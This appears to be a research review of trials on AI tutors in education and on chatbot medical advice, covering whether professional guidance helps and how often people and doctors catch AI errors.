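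Bartanen, an education professor, also doubts that the tutor lowered grades. Only about 15% of students with access used it, and about 40% of those used it only once. If the whole effect came from users, and a similar share of students used the tutor in the sections where grades fell by 0.37 standard deviations, it would have lowered users' grades by about 2.5 standard deviations. That is hard to believe, because it would move a student from the middle of the class to the bottom 1%.

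Something else must therefore have caused at least part of the fall. Students may have taken the new tutor as permission to use ChatGPT for everything, though this is a guess. The fall could also be due to chance, because only 30 instructors took part and a few strict markers could move the average. The estimate for all courses is also not statistically significant by the usual standard. But participation in online coursework fell by 0.90 standard deviations, which is a very large drop, so the trial shouldn't be dismissed as showing nothing.

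Liu and colleagues also sorted students' requests to the tutor. About 74% sought information, explanations or solutions, 11% involved practice or test preparation, and fewer than 1% asked for feedback on the student's own work. The 74% is not directly comparable with the 5% in Sierra Leone, because the Maryland category includes requests for explanations, which are often a good way to learn.

The instructors in the 19-university trial did much more. Most of their courses were in applied subjects such as statistics and data analysis. With technical support from the researchers, they built practice tutors, simulated clients for students to interview, and coaches that asked questions. Most required students to attempt a problem and explain their reasoning before they got an answer. This didn't always work. One instructor rewrote a prompt several times, but the chatbot still answered the discussion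 questions for students.

Li and colleagues compared classes that started using AI at once with classes that had to wait, looking at how exam scores in each group changed from earlier years. They attribute the gains to letting instructors design their own tools. That is plausible and would explain the contrast with Maryland, but no class in the trial received a ready-made chatbot for comparison. An instructor who spends weeks rethinking a course's exercises might improve the course even without AI.

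### What would isolate the teacher's effect?

Suppose one class has its usual lessons and another uses a chatbot with a teacher's guidance, and the second scores 0.26 standard deviations higher. The chatbot could account for 0.20 of that and the guidance for 0.06, or the other way round. To separate the two effects, a researcher also needs a class that uses the same chatbot without guidance. The difference in scores between the two chatbot classes is then the effect of the guidance.

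In Sierra Leone, teachers in both groups received the same training, so training alone can't explain the result. But no class used the four-step lesson without Gemini, or Gemini without the lesson, so the study can't separate their effects. The small classroom experiment in *Does AI Change How Students Learn?* has a similar problem. An economics instructor taught two sections of the same course, with 57 students in all, and banned AI in one section and allowed it in the other, with training and a requirement to disclose its use. Grades did not differ detectably between the sections. The training might have prevented harm from the AI, or neither might have mattered much.

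### Same chatbot, different guidance

Gallegos came closest to the right design, in an econometrics course at a Chilean university. He built a chatbot from ten semesters of course materials and made it available to all students. Before the midterm, he sent a randomly chosen third of students three emails encouraging them to use it. Before the final exam, he randomized again and sent about half the students three emails on how to use it. In these he recommended working step by step, as with a tutor, supplied prompts for generating practice questions and feedback, and told students to verify the answers.

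| | Emails encouraging use | Emails on how to use it |
|---|---|---|
| Students in the analysis | 303 | 289 |
| Effect on the share using the chatbot | +11 points | +11 points |
| Effect on the next exam, in standard deviations | +0.05 | +0.22 |

Emailed advice on how to use the chatbot raised the share of students who passed the final from 65% to about 77%. Among business students, whose exam had two parts, the gain came from open questions that required reasoning, with no clear change on multiple choice. Students who received the advice were also more likely to report using the chatbot much like a tutor. These results make sense if the emails got students to practise reasoning instead of collecting answers.

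The comparison between the two sets of emails is weaker than it looks, though. The margin of error for encouragement runs from about −0.17 to +0.28, which includes the 0.22 that Gallegos found for guidance. Students also had more reason to study for the final, which decided whether they could move on to the master's stage. The evidence that the guidance emails helped is solid, but it is less certain that encouragement alone does nothing.

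The guidance emails may also have helped for reasons unrelated to AI, since generating practice questions and working through them step by step is good study advice with or without a chatbot. The effect of reading the advice was probably larger than 0.22, because 35% of the comparison group also reported seeing it, in some cases through classmates.

The emails told students to verify the chatbot's answers, but Gallegos did not measure whether students caught more mistakes. No teacher explained the advice in class or looked at students' conversations with the chatbot. Three emails are very light mediation, so the result suggests that guidance can take little effort, but a teacher's effect in person could be larger or smaller.

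Other evidence also suggests that more use isn't enough. Oreopoulos and Low describe a trial in US elementary schools in which human tutors encouraged children to use a literacy program. The children used it more but didn't read any better. *How In-School Supervised Ed-Tech Support Produces Massive Learning Gains*, by Oreopoulos, Keyes-Krysakowski and Agarwal, reports a more hopeful result. All 83 of the Indian schools in the study had Khan Academy, and the researchers varied the support for supervised sessions. That is the right kind of comparison, but the students were using practice software, not a chatbot.

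Guidance that sounds sensible can also hinder learning. In *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort*, Fischer, Rau and Rilke (2025) randomly assigned 334 university students to study for a test with only a textbook, with an AI tutor available throughout, or with the tutor available only after they had read on their own, a rule many teachers would favour. Students who could use the tutor from the start scored 0.21 standard deviations higher than those who had to read first, perhaps because they got help as soon as they were confused. Teachers should probably not assume that making students wait helps.

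### Checking the reasoning

Software can require students to show that they understand something before they move on. Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues, in *Making AI Tutoring Productive*, tested this with more than 6,000 middle-school students, who practised mathematics with or without AI help. Some also had to show mastery by answering three questions in a row correctly. The mastery rule alone didn't improve scores on a test a week later. Combining it with AI looked more promising, but the gains were only marginally significant and mostly on material students had practised. A teacher could apply a similar rule by asking students to solve one more problem without help.

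Tutors can also check the AI's messages. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) reports a trial with 165 students at five British secondary schools, in which expert tutors reviewed each message drafted by Google's LearnLM model and could revise it before the student saw it. Oreopoulos and Low report that these students did at least as well as those who had human tutors alone. In the simple model's terms, reach was complete, because all the AI's advice went through a professional. But the trial had no group that received unreviewed messages, so it doesn't show how much the checking added. Few schools could afford to have an expert read every message.

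Oral discussion is an older way to test understanding, and chatbots help students less with it than with homework. *What's Old Is New* (2026) reports that students in a university probability course learned more with weekly small-group tutorials. They still handed in homework, but staff graded them only on how they did in the tutorial, so copying a solution earned no credit unless they could discuss it. The comparison group had graded homework, weekly sessions with teaching assistants, and advice not to use AI. Both groups took the same exams in class. Regular discussion with staff might have helped just as much before chatbots existed, so the result is stronger evidence for tutorials than for any particular rule about AI.

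## Does a professional's guidance change how far people rely on a source?

Researchers could test this directly by giving everyone the same chatbot, as Gallegos did with his students in Chile, and randomly choosing who also gets guidance from a professional. They would then count how often each group followed right answers and how often it followed wrong ones. Nobody seems to have published such a trial with patients or the general public, though one may be registered.

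The most closely related trials vary whether people have access to a chatbot. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026) randomly assigned 1,298 people to get help from either a chatbot or another source as they worked through ten medical scenarios. This experiment and the one in Sichuan both test what a chatbot adds, so they do not show what a professional adds to a chatbot.

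The missing trial would have to be fairly large. If guidance cut the share of wrong answers people follow from 60% to 50%, and each person saw one wrong answer, researchers would need about 390 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the change. If the guidance reached only 30% of the people assigned to it, the average difference would shrink to 3 percentage points and each group would need more than 4,000 people. Researchers would probably have to use invented cases with planted mistakes, because relying on a chatbot's real mistakes would require even more people.

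Without that trial, the best available evidence comes from doctors who referred patients to websites, from experiments that changed the stated source of medical advice, and from attempts to teach or warn adults about AI.

### Better judgement or more distrust?

Guidance could make people follow fewer wrong answers either by improving their discrimination, meaning their ability to tell wrong answers from right ones, or by making them distrust every answer. When most answers are right, distrusting all of them could lead people to reject many right answers.

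As an invented example, suppose a chatbot gives 100 answers, 80 right and 20 wrong, and people at first follow 90% of each kind.

| | No guidance | A general warning | Help in spotting errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers followed | 72 of 80 (90%) | 48 of 80 (60%) | 68 of 80 (85%) |
| Wrong answers followed (over-reliance) | 18 of 20 (90%) | 12 of 20 (60%) | 8 of 20 (40%) |
| Right answers rejected (under-reliance) | 8 | 32 | 12 |
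| Appropriate decisions in all | 74 | 56 | 80 |

The general warning cuts over-reliance from 18 cases to 12 but adds 24 cases of under-reliance. It would be worth giving only if following a wrong answer did more than four times as much harm as rejecting a right one. That could be true of advice about doubling the dose of a dangerous drug, but probably not of most health questions.

This warning would look successful in an experiment that showed people only wrong answers. Several earlier experiments listed in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) measured reliance on incorrect answers only, so a drop in reliance could reflect either better judgement or general distrust.

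A simple check is to subtract the share of wrong answers people follow from the share of right answers they follow. In the example, the gap is zero both without guidance and after the warning, but 45 points after help in spotting errors. Real gaps can be small. The totals in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* imply that participants followed about 72% of right advice and 61% of wrong advice, a gap of 11 points. Adding explanations and detail made participants follow more advice but barely changed the gap.

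Something similar can happen with doctors. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), physicians who had been wrong on their own adopted right AI advice 77% of the time when it had a supporting citation and 34% of the time when it didn't. But physicians who had been right on their own resisted wrong advice 35% of the time when it had a citation and 92% of the time when it didn't. Answers with and without citations may have differed in other ways, but the citation seems to have made doctors more willing to follow the AI whether or not it was right. A professional's endorsement of a chatbot could have the same effect on patients.

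### Do people use the website a doctor recommends?

In 2002 the American College of Physicians Foundation and the US National Library of Medicine started a programme called Information Rx. It gave doctors prescription pads for directing patients to pages on MedlinePlus, the library's free health website. *Leveraging MedlinePlus to Improve Health Information Access Among Patients and Caregivers* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 28 studies of this and other ways of getting MedlinePlus to patients. Twenty-four reported benefits such as greater satisfaction, confidence or use of online information, but only four measured health. The National Library of Medicine funded about half of the studies.

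The most relevant trial for reliance, *A randomized controlled trial of an information prescription for pediatric patient education* (D'Alessandro, Kreiter and colleagues, 2004), compared 97 parents who received an information prescription from a pediatrician with 100 who didn't. Two to three weeks later, the parents with prescriptions reported using the internet more for information about children's health. Pediatricians had prescribed 51 of the 77 online resources these parents used. This suggests that a doctor can influence where people look, although only 32% of the parents with prescriptions used them. The trial also offered these parents computer training, which could explain some of the increase in internet use.

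Parents in that trial reported their own use. Coberly, Austin Boren and colleagues (2012), in *MedlinePlus-based health information prescriptions*, instead tracked log-ins by 592 patients at two Missouri clinics. They randomly assigned patients to get the prescription on paper or by email, and 23% of the paper group and 38% of the email group logged in. Every patient got a prescription, so the trial compares the two delivery methods but doesn't measure the effect of getting a prescription.

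Coberly and colleagues also surveyed the patients who had logged in, and only 56% of those who replied said the information was more interesting or appealing because their doctor had prescribed it. The doctor's recommendation presumably mattered even less to many of the patients who never logged in. Those the researchers phoned said they had lacked time, forgotten or lost the instructions, or changed their minds.

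An earlier study by the same group did include patients who received no prescription. Yu and colleagues report that 35% of the patients who were emailed a prescription had heard of MedlinePlus, compared with 20% of the others. However, the registry entry reproduced by Syfrah (2008) lists the study as non-randomised, so the groups may have differed from the start.

Some patients don't remember the recommendation. In one study that Yu and colleagues reviewed, all the doctors agreed that information prescriptions were beneficial, but only 14% of patients recalled being referred to MedlinePlus. At a health centre that promoted the website heavily, clinicians' recommendations rose from 21% to 43%, while patients' use rose from 2% to 6%. Most patients probably won't follow a doctor's recommendation to use a safer chatbot, or to use a website instead of a chatbot.

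The effect on errors would then be modest. In the simple model, steering people to a better source lowers *e*, the share of advice that is wrong. If 30% of patients switch from a chatbot that is wrong 20% of the time to a source that is wrong 5% of the time, *e* falls from 20% to 15.5%. Even this assumes that those patients stop using the chatbot. *The Patient-Physician Relationship in the Internet Age*, an early discussion of the idea, predicted that patients would read what the doctor suggested and then look for a second opinion online. In the Missouri survey, 39% of patients had visited other sites about their condition.

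### Did information prescriptions improve health?

Patients can learn from prescribed information. Yu and colleagues describe a study of 160 people with diabetes in which those who received materials suited to their reading level and preferred format knew more about the disease two and six weeks later. Prescribed information affects behavior and health less consistently.

The largest trial found almost no effect. *Does providing prescription information or services improve medication adherence* (2013) reports on 3,940 patients who left three US emergency departments with a prescription for medicine. They were randomly assigned to receive MedlinePlus information about the drug, practical help with getting it, both, or usual care. A week later, 88% of the patients reached by phone had filled the prescription and 48% said they were taking the medicine as prescribed, with no significant differences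 between the groups overall. The few signs of benefit all involved practical help. The result is useful because it concerns what people did, not just what they read. But it is weaker evidence about a professional's influence, because a research assistant went through the information with patients, not a doctor or pharmacist.

A smaller study followed 108 people with diabetes for a year. Those who received MedlinePlus tutorials and a prescription became more likely to use the internet to learn about health, but their weight, blood pressure and blood sugar were no better than the comparison group's.

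Two Iranian trials reported much better results. In the first, which Yu and colleagues include in their review, 7 heart-failure patients who received prescribed information died within a year, compared with 15 in the control group. The confidence interval for the relative risk was 0.20 to 1.06, so the result is compatible with no effect.

The second trial, *Effect of physician prescribed information to the inflammatory bowel disease patients* (Zarea Gavgani, Akbari-Ekdelu and colleagues, 2026), randomly assigned 160 recently diagnosed patients to receive an information prescription or not. After four months, 15% of those with a prescription had relapsed, compared with 42.5% of the others. That would be an impressive result for a drug, and there are reasons to doubt it. Patients knew which group they were in, and the researchers identified relapses partly by asking them. The information group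 was also about six years younger on average, a larger difference than random assignment usually produces. The abstract gives the control group's relapse rate at two months as 87.5%, but the results table gives it as 31.3%. The table's figure is much more plausible, given that the rate was 42.5% at four months.

The Iranian patients also received a prepared document, not just a web address. A medical librarian wrote each one in simple Persian, covering the doctor's recommended treatment, the evidence for it and instructions for self-care, and the doctor approved it. Documents based on research evidence usually took the librarian 30 to 45 minutes, though adapting an existing one took a minute or two. Patients didn't have to find anything themselves. By contrast, Bianchini, Puliani and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of health information prescription in thyroid cancer*, sent 101 Italian patients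 to a library outside the hospital to collect their materials, and 26% went. Those who went were no better at attending follow-up appointments, although they had chosen to go and the pandemic had restricted access.

If the Iranian benefit is real, it could come from the information itself, the doctor's approval, or the extra attention. To isolate the professional's influence, researchers would have to give both groups the same document and tell only one group that their doctor had approved it. These trials provide evidence about steering people towards good advice. Because doctors and librarians had already chosen sources they considered reliable, no trial tested whether they could help patients recognise and reject bad advice.

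### Does a doctor's name make people follow advice?

Labelling experiments come closer to isolating a professional's influence, because everyone reads the same words and only the stated source changes. *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice* (Reis, Reis and Kunde, 2024) reports two such studies, in which 2,280 people read medical questions and answers on subjects such as acid reflux and giving up smoking. The researchers said the answers came from a doctor, an AI chatbot, or a doctor working with AI. ChatGPT had drafted all of the answers, and a doctor had checked them.

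People rated the answers as more reliable and empathetic when they thought a doctor alone had written them. In the second study, people were also less willing to follow the advice when the label mentioned AI. These differences were small, mostly around 0.3 standard deviations. In the first study, people rated answers labeled as coming from both AI and a doctor no higher than answers labeled as coming from AI alone.

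The second study also tested whether people wanted to try the source of the advice, by letting them save a link to the platform that had supposedly produced the answers. Among people told the answers came from a doctor, 19.3% saved the link, compared with 18.5% of those told they came from AI and 22.9% of those told they came from both. These differences could be due to chance. The label therefore affected what people said about the advice but had no detectable effect on whether they saved the link, which is a much smaller step than taking a medicine.

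All the answers were accurate, so these experiments can't show whether a doctor's name helps people tell accurate answers from inaccurate ones. If people acted on their ratings, the AI label would only make them rely less on accurate answers.

Later research suggests that the content of advice can matter as much as its stated source. Landrum, Verma and Kehrberg (2026), in *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice*, told 1,502 American adults that advice came from a human nurse, a specialised "AI nurse" or ChatGPT. People found the human nurse's advice the most credible, but whether the advice matched common sense had about as large an effect as the stated source, and sometimes a larger one. Some people read that a person with chest discomfort should go to the emergency room, while others read that the person probably had acid reflux and should treat that. The second answer was accurate for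 the case but surprising, and people found it less credible.

This is a problem for professionals as well as chatbots. A doctor most needs to be believed when the right answer is not the obvious one, and a title seems to be of limited help then. It may also help least with the people who are hardest to persuade. Landrum and colleagues found that people who were more sceptical of medicine rated the human nurse as less competent and the AI nurse as more competent.

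Endorsement by a professional looks more useful in some other studies. In *Key Information Influencing Patient Decision-Making About AI in Health Care*, Zhu, Stroud and colleagues (2026) showed 340 US patients labels for an imaginary smartwatch app that detects an irregular heartbeat. Patients trusted the app more, and were more inclined to use it, when the label said their own provider had verified the results. Information about the app's accuracy, its approval by a regulator and its advantages over usual care also increased both trust and intention to use it. Odds ratios for the four kinds of information ranged from 1.47 to 1.73. The review *Exploring trust factors in AI-healthcare integration* cites three studies in which patients were more likely to trust AI that their clinical team endorsed. People interviewed for *Users' Perceptions and Trust in AI in Direct-to-Consumer mHealth* also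 said a doctor's recommendation would make them more willing to use a health app.

These results may not conflict with those of Reis and colleagues, because an unnamed doctor who checks answers on a website is different from a patient's own doctor, who knows her history, and a heart monitor is different from a chatbot. But all of this evidence concerns what people say they would do, and none of it shows that an endorsement helps them notice when the AI is wrong.

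Doctors may also lose some credibility when patients associate them with AI. *Public Perception of Physicians Who Use Artificial Intelligence* describes an experiment in which 1,276 adults rated doctors as less competent, trustworthy and empathetic if a description mentioned that they used AI. Average willingness to make an appointment fell from 3.61 points to 3.15 when the doctor used AI to help with treatment, and to 3.32 when the AI only did administrative work. Some patients may react similarly to a doctor who recommends a chatbot, although that isn't the same as using one to treat them.

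Patients seem to favor their doctor when the doctor and an AI actually disagree. Ding and Wang surveyed and interviewed Chinese AI users, who reported few conflicts between AI and their doctors and rarely sided with the AI when there was one. Most asked for clarification, reinterpreted the AI's answer in light of the doctor's explanation, or consulted another doctor. These experiences are closer to ordinary situations than studies that label the source of advice in an invented case. However, participants were describing their own past behavior, and nobody checked whether the doctor or the AI had been right.

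### Do warnings and lessons help people spot mistakes?

Many chatbots already warn that they may be wrong or aren't doctors. In *But it sounded confident*, Denecke and Gabarron (2026) asked 115 people, mostly in Europe, to judge 15 chatbot answers about problems such as chest pain and a child's fever. The researchers judged ten of the answers accurate and five inaccurate. Seven of the 15 carried a disclaimer.

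People were fairly good at telling accurate answers from inaccurate ones. On average, 75% agreed that an accurate answer was accurate, while 23% said the same of an inaccurate one. They did worst on an inaccurate answer about a headache with disturbed vision, which 36% thought was accurate. The disclaimers had mixed effects on whether people said they would seek a second opinion. The researchers did not vary disclaimers independently of the answers' content, so this is only weak evidence that disclaimers fail. The gap between 75% and 23% may also be larger than it would be in ordinary use, because being asked repeatedly whether advice is accurate encourages people to look for mistakes.

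Lessons about AI can change how people feel about it. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), 141 people played a language model in training, while a control group of 133 did another activity. Afterwards, the trained group rated their own knowledge of AI higher, at 55.2 points compared with 51.4. Trust in AI fell by 0.43 points in the trained group and 0.37 in the control group. The researchers suggest that trust fell in both groups because both activities discussed AI's limitations. If so, just mentioning the limitations may have lowered trust about as much as the full training did. Neither result shows whether people became better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

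Some evidence suggests that knowledge and distrust have different effects. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) found that people who knew more about chatbots were better at identifying accurate answers when AI misled them. Being sceptical and checking only with a web search also reduced over-reliance, but the paper concluded that this was not necessarily an ideal strategy. It found that checking with another AI tool could be an alternative. But people who know a lot about chatbots may also be better educated or more used to checking facts, so the result doesn't show that a lesson would give others the same skill.

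Doctors who follow Shpiner's advice and say which parts of a chatbot's answer are right and which are wrong might help patients tell good advice from bad more than a general warning does. For example, a patient who learns that an answer was wrong because it didn't account for her kidney disease can check for that problem next time. But none of these studies tested this kind of feedback.

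## Are professionals better judges of chatbot advice than the people who ask for it?

Doctors are probably better than patients at noticing what a chatbot's answer leaves out and judging whether it fits the person who asked. But they aren't clearly better than the chatbot at diagnosis, and they often accept wrong suggestions from AI.

### People often miss the right answer on their screen

The best evidence on how people manage without a professional is *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, an Oxford-led trial with 1,298 UK adults. Participants imagined having the symptoms in one or two written scenarios, such as a student's sudden and very severe headache. They listed conditions that might explain the symptoms and chose what to do, from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned them to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command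 R+ or whatever they normally would, which was mostly a web search or their own knowledge.

| | Named at least one relevant condition |
|---|---|
| Chatbots given the full scenario | 94.9% |
| Chatbots in conversation with participants | 66–73% |
| Participants' final answers after using a chatbot | under 34.5% |

The chatbot users were worse at naming a relevant condition than people without a chatbot, whose odds of doing so were 1.76 times as high. The chatbot users were no better at choosing the right level of care, which they did less than 44.2% of the time. The chatbots alone chose the right level only 56.3% of the time.

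Part of the loss came from what people typed. The researchers read 30 conversations closely, and in 16 of them the person's first message left out important information. The person mentioned more symptoms later in only 7 of those 16. The chatbots made mistakes too. Two people described the symptoms of bleeding around the brain in very similar words, but the chatbot told one to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care.

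The larger loss came after the chatbot had mentioned a relevant condition. Chatbots suggested about 2.2 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were relevant. Of the conditions participants then listed, 38.7% were relevant, only slightly better than the roughly 34% expected from choosing among the chatbot's suggestions at random.

The trial showed that people got much less from a chatbot than it could have offered, but no doctors advised participants, so it can't show whether a doctor would have made up the difference. The participants also weren't ill, and someone with a real headache might describe it more fully, or panic and describe it worse.

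The three models are also old, since the researchers collected their data between August and October 2024. Nobody seems to have repeated the experiment with 2026 models. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (August 2026) still cites the Oxford results as evidence of what happens when patients use chatbots. A newer chatbot could do better by asking about symptoms people haven't mentioned, but they would still have to choose among its suggestions.

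Tests of newer models have mostly used questions that researchers wrote or selected. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, OpenAI's health service recommended care that was not urgent enough in 52% of emergencies. It handled strokes and severe allergic reactions correctly but told patients with diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes, to get checked within 24 to 48 hours.

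The format of that test may have caused some of the failures. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) tested five leading models on 17 scenarios, presented both in a similar rigid format and as messages like those a patient might write. The natural messages raised accuracy by 6.4 percentage points, and the models handled diabetic ketoacidosis correctly every time. Forcing the models to choose one of four lettered options caused many of the errors. However, ordinary people didn't write the messages or decide what to do with the replies, and the Oxford participants had trouble with those steps.

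### Can people tell that an answer is wrong?

Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) tested this more directly in *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*. They took 150 questions from a website where doctors answer the public, and had GPT-3, an early language model, answer them too. Four physicians rated the accuracy of GPT-3's answers. About 100 people then read a selection of answers without knowing the source. They judged 95% of the high-accuracy AI answers valid, 87% of the low-accuracy ones, and 81% of the doctors' answers. They also said they were about as likely to follow the low-accuracy AI answers as the doctors'.

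The gap between 95% and 87% is much smaller than the one Denecke and Gabarron found between accurate and inaccurate chatbot answers. One reason may be that many of the low-accuracy answers weren't plainly wrong. An answer counted as low-accuracy even if three physicians said "maybe" and the fourth said "yes". The study is better evidence that people can't detect doubtful advice than that they accept obviously harmful advice.

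Omissions are even harder to detect. *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (2026) points out that a false statement may contradict something the patient already knows, but an answer that leaves out a dangerous drug interaction gives no sign that anything is missing. This is a strong argument for involving a professional, provided the professional notices the omission.

### Doctors with a chatbot do about as well as the chatbot

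A Stanford-led trial, *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks*, examined doctors' decisions about treatment and further tests, which often have no single right answer. In 2023 and 2024, the researchers gave 92 doctors five written cases based on real patients. All the doctors could use the internet and medical references, and half could also use GPT-4.

| | Average score |
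|---|---|
| GPT-4 alone | 43.7% |
| Doctors with GPT-4 | 43.0% |
| Doctors without GPT-4 | 35.7% |

*Study suggests physician's medical decisions benefit from chatbot* (Armitage, 2025), Stanford's own account, reports that GPT-4 alone outperformed doctors who had only the internet and references. That difference could be due to chance, because GPT-4 answered each case only five times. The evidence that having GPT-4 helps doctors is stronger, but the scoring rewarded good points without penalising bad ones, which favours long answers. Adjusting for length reduced the benefit from 6.5 points to 3.7.

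The doctors therefore added nothing measurable to what GPT-4 could do alone. This casts doubt on the idea that a professional improves a chatbot's advice, although these doctors were using GPT-4 for help, not checking advice it had given a patient. The Conversation's *AI is now very good at diagnosing health problems* (2026) argues that doctors are still better at weighing treatment options. If so, their advantage probably comes from things a written case leaves out, such as what the patient is willing to tolerate.

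A later trial by some of the same researchers tested whether the doctor or the AI should give an opinion first. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues gave 70 doctors a version of GPT-4 that compared its diagnosis with theirs and commented on both. Doctors scored 85% when they saw the AI's opinion first, 82% when they gave their own first, and 75% without AI. The difference between 85% and 82% could be due to chance. The AI alone scored 87% or 90%, depending on which of the paper's figures one uses, but was not significantly better than the doctors with AI.

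A patient who opens an appointment with ChatGPT's diagnosis gives the doctor the AI's opinion first. In the trial, this order did no harm on average, and doctors who saw the AI's opinion first scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps than those who saw it second. But the AI was usually right, so being influenced by it early generally helped. Even so, when doctors gave their own answers first, seeing the AI's opinion lowered their scores on diagnosis and next steps in 12 cases and raised them in 52.

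Putting the AI second caused a different problem, because it tended to repeat the doctor's diagnoses. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's list included all three of the doctor's diagnoses 48% of the time when it went second, despite instructions to disregard the doctor's view, compared with 3% when it went first. A patient who tells a chatbot what her doctor thinks, then asks for a second opinion, may only hear the doctor's opinion repeated. A doctor who uses a chatbot to check a patient's theory could have the same problem.

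*Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) combined results from several studies and found that doctors working with an AI did not always outperform the AI alone. Better decisions also don't necessarily make patients healthier. *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* (NIHR Birmingham BRC, 2026) reports that in a large trial in real clinics, an AI tool improved clinicians' decisions but did not significantly change patients' short-term outcomes.

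### How often do doctors catch a wrong suggestion?

When the AI is usually right, a trial can't show much about whether doctors notice its errors. Some researchers have therefore planted errors deliberately.

In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 doctors in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases with optional suggestions from ChatGPT-4o. All had completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. For half the doctors, the researchers put errors into the suggestions for three of the six cases. These doctors chose the right diagnosis 76.1% of the time, compared with 90.5% for those who got error-free suggestions.

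The 76.1% covers all six cases. If these doctors did as well as the others on the three cases without errors, they must have been right in about 62% of the cases with errors. The researchers' adjusted estimate implies about 54%. Even that may be too high for those who consulted ChatGPT, because NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that only about 70% of these doctors did, and the rest couldn't have been misled by it.

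*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with ratings that supposedly came from an AI. The first 10 ratings were right, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Radiologists at all levels of experience were right about 80% of the time when the suggested rating was right. When it was wrong, very experienced radiologists were right 45.5% of the time and inexperienced ones 19.8%.

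An older result, cited in *Black Box Warning*, is more encouraging. When a computer wrongly read heart traces as showing atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, clinicians accepted the mistake in a quarter of cases.

| Professionals | Wrong suggestions caught | Right suggestions rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced radiologists | 20% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced radiologists | 25% | 19% |
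| Very experienced radiologists | 46% | 18% |
| Doctors in Pakistan with AI training | 54–62% | about 10% |
| Clinicians reading heart traces | about 75% | not known |

*Inferred from the published accuracy figures. For the radiologists and the doctors in Pakistan, a wrong suggestion counts as caught if the professional still gave the right answer, and a right one as rejected if the professional gave a wrong answer.*

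These catch rates are all below the 80% in the earlier example. Someone who accepted every suggestion on the last 40 mammograms would have been right 70% of the time. At the rates in the table, very experienced radiologists would have been right about 71% of the time and inexperienced ones about 62%.

These figures may not apply to a doctor whose patient brings in a chatbot's answer. The radiologists thought they were using a new product made for their job, while a doctor may be more suspicious of something a patient found at home. But in the citation experiment described earlier, doctors accepted wrong AI advice much more often when it had a citation, and a patient's chatbot may well provide one.

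Experience seems to help professionals judge AI advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that junior trainees and non-specialists agree with wrong AI suggestions more often than others. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, AI suggestions helped less experienced doctors diagnose rare blood diseases but did not help specialists. A family doctor who rarely sees a disease may therefore benefit most when a patient's chatbot gives correct advice, but also be the least able to spot its mistakes.

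All these experiments tested doctors or other clinicians, and the surveys of pharmacists don't provide a catch rate.

### Do doctors reject right advice because it came from AI?

The rejection rates in the table are rough because a radiologist who gave a wrong rating after a correct suggestion may have misread the image without thinking much about the AI. No study here directly measured how often professionals talk patients out of correct chatbot advice.

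In a study by Shekar and colleagues, three physicians who knew which answers came from AI rated them lower than doctors' answers for accuracy, strength and completeness. Six other physicians, who didn't know, rated the two kinds of answer about the same. Knowing the source seems to have made physicians harsher, but the groups were small, so some of the difference may reflect who was in each group.

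This complicates the case for disclosure. A patient who says "ChatGPT thinks it's my thyroid" gives the doctor a chance to correct the chatbot, but the doctor might judge the idea more fairly if she presented it as her own. But a doctor who is suspicious of AI may also catch more of its mistakes. Which effect is larger probably depends on the doctor, and the American doctors who felt that patients were challenging their authority seem most likely to reject good advice.

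Doctors can also be wrong about subjects on which a chatbot is reliable. *Catch the Patient, Not the AI* (2026) notes that a chatbot may flag a diagnostic error the clinician missed. Doctors can't always settle a disagreement by consulting an AI tool made for them, because general chatbots sometimes do better. In a 2026 comparison reported by TechTarget, Gemini, GPT-5.2 and Claude answered between 90.2% and 97.4% of medical exam questions correctly, while OpenEvidence and UpToDate's AI tool, both made for doctors, scored 89.6% and 88.4%. The general chatbots also did better on 100 questions that doctors had asked at work. Twelve physicians graded those answers without knowing which tool had written them, heise online's *Medicine* reports. But OpenEvidence did much better than ChatGPT in the earlier test on antipsychotic injections, so the best tool probably depends on the question.

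### What a professional can find out

The strongest case for professionals is that they can get information the chatbot never had. Patients often don't know which symptoms matter, and doctors are trained to ask. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* cites a classic study of 80 new outpatients. For 66 of them, the doctor's diagnosis based on the referral letter and the patient's history matched the one finally accepted. A doctor can also feel an abdomen, look in an ear, or remember that the patient reacted badly to a drug two years ago.

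This kind of checking could correct many of the failures in the Oxford trial. If a patient told the chatbot about her headache but not that it came on suddenly, a doctor who only reads the reply may find nothing wrong with it. A doctor who takes the history again has a good chance of finding the missing detail. The written cases in the Stanford trials didn't test this advantage because they already gave both the doctors and the AI the relevant facts.

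Chatbots can also take medical histories. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026), 98 patients at a Boston clinic talked to Google's chatbot up to five days before an appointment, while doctors watched the conversations live. The doctors never had to stop a conversation for any of the preset safety reasons, though they corrected or added to as many as six, according to Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026). Hits Radio's *Study says AI chatbots could safely help diagnose patients before GPs* reports that the chatbot's suggestions matched the eventual diagnosis in more than half of cases. The study had no comparison group, and Google's parent company paid for it. At most about 6% of the conversations needed a doctor's help, assuming the doctors noticed every serious mistake, which they may not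 have.

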